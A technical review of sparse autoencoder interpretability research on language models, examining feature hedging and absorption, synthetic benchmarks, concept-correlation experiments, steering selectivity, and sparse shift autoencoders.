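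Chanin and colleagues trained single-feature SAEs on two perpendicular concepts and varied how they occurred together. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented the more common one correctly, and the bias absorbed the other. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, in 20% of cases, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because including the second concept never made the feature active more often.

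The penalty did help when the second concept could also occur alone but was still more likely alongside the first. The feature was mixed with a penalty of 0.001 and pure with 0.1, because mixing in this case makes the feature fire on extra inputs, which the penalty discourages. With negatively correlated concepts, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, and the penalty again made no difference. SAEs with two features learned both concepts correctly in the last two cases, so correlation of that strength was not enough on its own to cause the problem.

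Unlike hedging, feature absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. It arises when one concept implies another. For example, a feature for American cities may fail to fire on Detroit because a separate Detroit feature already covers it. Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging.

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. If an old feature included a component of a missing concept, it should lose that component once the concept has its own feature. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, hedging was far greater at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at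 65,536. In one case, a new feature for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an older feature for a more general kind of link.

### Tests on data with known features

Synthetic data let researchers compare the features an SAE learns directly with the true ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a model with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. It draws correlated Gaussian variables and switches a feature on when its variable passes a threshold. Most features also belong to hierarchies, in which a child can be active only if its parent is. The standard test trains an SAE with 4,096 features on 200 million samples.

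None of the five types of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested groups of features must each rebuild the input alone, had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction. This is slightly surprising because Chanin and colleagues had found that Matryoshka SAEs are more prone to hedging, since their smallest groups behave like narrow SAEs. Avoiding absorption may matter more than avoiding hedging on this benchmark, where hierarchies are common and the added correlation is weak.

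The MCC in this test compares decoder directions by cosine similarity and doesn't use correlations between activations. It also averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so an SAE could score 1 while missing 12,288 features. Random directions would score about 0.16.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can fail to recover features even when the features are independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four architectures explained 71% of the variance in synthetic data with independent features but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real language models, SAEs with frozen random components matched fully trained ones in reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. An evaluator therefore needs to run the same test on data with independent features before attributing a poor result to correlation.

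"Correlated features" can also mean features whose true directions are similar, whether or not the concepts occur together. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) varies this similarity and warns that one learned direction can then resemble several true ones, which makes recovery scores harder to interpret.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

The most direct test on language models comes from Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has four labels:

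- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

They then correlated positive sentiment with the science domain in the training data by including more sentences with both, varying the strength of the correlation from 0 to 1. The test sentences stayed balanced.

The team trained several kinds of SAE on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with linear probes. To compute MCC, they treated each of the 11 concept values as a yes-or-no variable, chose the feature that correlated best with it on the training data, and measured that correlation on the test data. This version of MCC doesn't require one-to-one matching, so the same feature may be chosen for several values.

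| Method | MCC as the training correlation rises |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | highest up to 0.9; steady up to 0.5, with a sharp drop from 0.9 |
| SpADE, an SAE that allows irregular concept shapes | steady up to 0.5, then falls |
| Top-K SAE | among the best SAEs, but weaker on positive sentiment |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | best or nearly best without labels; steady up to 1 |
| Public SAEs trained on ordinary text | close to the best SAEs; not trained on the correlated sentences |

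The probes usually performed much better, so labels are the better choice for someone who already knows which concepts to look for. A second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, gave similar results.

DCI helped explain why the SAEs' MCCs were low. Informativeness was high, as was explicitness, which measures how well simple probes can recover the concepts. Disentanglement was also high, meaning that most features helped predict only one concept, but completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. Probes restricted to a limited number of features generally needed about ten before their performance levelled off, and with ReLU SAEs performance was still rising at 50.

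When thousands of features are scored against four concepts, a high disentanglement score is weak evidence that the encoder separates them, because extra codes can raise the score even for encoders that mix concepts. The models' original activations are a partial control, because they also have hundreds or thousands of codes but scored lower.

### Could the scores be chance?

The best match among thousands of features could look good by chance. The Top-K SAEs keep at most 128 features active, and Mueller and colleagues report that on average 2.4% of features were active on Pythia and 0.6% on Gemma. This implies at most about 5,300 features for Pythia and 21,000 for Gemma. For $m$ features and $n = 1{,}007$ sentences, the formula $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ gives chance levels of 0.13 and 0.14, respectively.

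Those levels would apply if Mueller and colleagues had chosen and scored the features on the same sentences. They chose the features on the much larger training set, so a feature unrelated to a concept should have an average test correlation near zero, with a standard error of about 0.03. The small test set is therefore not a serious problem for their MCCs.

### Steering one concept and measuring the others

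High disentanglement suggests that steering a feature should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the feature best correlated with a concept to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

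$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|S_{ij}|},\qquad
\text{independence}_i=\frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|S_{ji}|},$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the *other* concepts. Selectivity is low if the feature for science also changes sentiment, tense or voice. Independence is low if features for those concepts also change science. Neither score has an upper limit of 1. The table gives averages.

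| SAE and training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift, 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

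A selectivity of 0.3 means the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. Since they are spread over seven to nine other values, each side effect averages about 40% of the intended effect. If steering changed every value equally, selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14. Some features did much better than average, and the highest independence score was 1.67.

The scores somewhat overstate the side effects, because raising the odds of past tense lowers the odds of present tense and the sum counts both. The side effects are still large, and correlation in the training data doesn't explain them. When the correlation increases from 0.1 to 0.9, six of the twelve averages rise and six fall.

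### Why additive effects can still have side effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The match was almost perfect, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 at both correlations. They call such features disjoint, because the effect of one doesn't depend on the other.

Additivity does not show how many concepts a feature changes. An example is the hedged toxicity feature with decoder direction $d_1+0.8\,d_2$, assuming the log-odds change in proportion to the amount added along each direction.

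| Steering | Change in toxicity | Change in topic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity feature | 1 | 0.8 |
| Topic feature | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1.8 |

Steering toxicity also changes the topic, even though the effects add up exactly. The encoder can still detect toxicity perfectly, so this would not lower the DCI score, which depends on what activates a feature and not on what its decoder direction adds to the model during steering.

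For sparse shift autoencoders, additivity may hold by construction. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which is also the layer the probe uses. If steering and a linear probe are applied to the same activations, the change in the probe's output from steering features together is always the sum of the changes from steering each one separately, whatever the directions are. For the other SAEs, several layers lie between the steering and the probe, so additivity is more informative. Steering with random directions would show whether it depends on the features.

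### How far the steering result can be trusted

Features that detect a concept may differ from those that control it in the output, so choosing features by correlation could understate the SAEs' performance. Mueller and colleagues repeated the tests with features chosen by their estimated effect on a final-layer probe. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly, so the choice of features doesn't explain the side effects.

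Using probes to judge the effects of steering is a bigger concern. On unsteered sentences, the probes were accurate for their own concepts and at chance for the others, so they weren't biased in the way a toxicity classifier can be. But setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations unlike any the probes saw in training, so their readings may not match the text the model would write. Mueller and colleagues show only a few examples of generated text. Repeating the selectivity test at lower strengths and labelling the generated text for all four concepts would help settle this.

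The concepts are also few and categorical, and the sentences come from templates. The experiment shows that high disentanglement and poor selectivity can occur together, but not how often they do in SAEs trained on ordinary text.

### Training on differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* proposes training an autoencoder on pairs of texts. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the difference between the two texts' activations from as few codes as possible. Two texts usually share many concepts, which cancel out in the difference.

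The paper proves that the codes recover the changes in individual concepts, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent.
- There are as many codes as varying concepts.
- The pairs are diverse enough that no two concepts always change together.
- The sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution.

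The paper's method allows concepts to be correlated. The paper also suggests that pairs can be formed by drawing any two texts at random, which would make the method take very little effort.

The last condition matters a lot for yes-or-no concepts. In the running example, a pair of codes for the changes in toxicity and topic rebuilds the differences exactly. So does a mixed pair, in which one code is the change in topic and the other is the change in toxicity minus the change in topic.

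| Change between two random texts | Share of pairs | Active separate codes | Active mixed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Both, in the same direction | 40.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Toxicity only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Topic only | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1.00** | **0.69** |

The mixed codes are sparser, so training for sparsity favours them. Steering with the mixed topic code would also make a text more toxic. If both concepts varied continuously in strength, their changes would almost never cancel exactly, and the mixed codes would average 1.09 active codes. The separate codes would then be sparser, as the theorem guarantees. The separate codes are also sparser on edited pairs in which only one concept changes, because the mixed codes average 1.5 active codes if half the edits change each concept.

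This makes it hard to interpret the steady MCC that Mueller and colleagues report for sparse shift autoencoders. They attribute it to the theory, but they drew sentences at random and labelled them with categorical concepts. At a correlation of 1, science and positive sentiment also always change together, which violates another of the theory's conditions. The result may come from how the language models already represent these concepts.

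### What the paired-text experiments show

The original experiments used word pairs and existing data sets. The table compares the sparse shift autoencoder's MCC with the best result from any other autoencoder.

| Data | Gemma: sparse shift | Gemma: best other | Pythia: sparse shift | Pythia: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and language, one or both change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
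| "Correlated" languages | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The method usually comes first, but only one of its leads is large, and that lead nearly disappears on Pythia. Probes trained with labels did much better on several of the real data sets, with MCCs of 0.97 and 0.95 on Bias in Bios.

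The large gap is on the data set meant to test correlation. Each pair translates a word between English and either French or German, so exactly one of the two concepts changes. This is close to the ideal case for the method, unlike the running example, where both concepts usually change together.

The word-pair data sets contain only about 100 to 200 samples each. Outside the tests with a known number of concepts, the autoencoders had as many codes as the model's activations have dimensions, 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. If the same samples were used to choose and score the codes, the chance level would be between 0.28 and 0.39. Other autoencoders scored 0.50 to 0.58 on the "correlated" data, which is not far above that level.

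In a separate test on the word pairs, MCC was 0.99 when the number of codes equalled the number of varying concepts, and between 0.70 and 0.76 when there were more codes. But steering was more accurate with the extra codes, as measured by how closely the steered activations resembled those of the target text. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* concludes that MCC is not enough to compare models for steering.

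### Larger models

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models with up to 9 billion parameters. To score interpretability, a language model judged how well descriptions of the features predicted when those features would be active. To score steering, it judged whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering improved but the correlation disappeared.

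Two studies suggest why choosing one feature by its correlation with a concept often works poorly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, which fits the finding that SAEs split a concept over many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that a single feature's effects on a model's output usually span several directions and can depend on the prompt. A feature that is selective on one set of prompts may therefore not be selective on another.

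Wang and colleagues test larger models than Mueller and colleagues do, but they steer one concept at a time and don't measure changes in other named concepts. A toxicity feature that also moved every text towards politics could still get the top score from their judge, as long as the text was fluent and followed the instruction.
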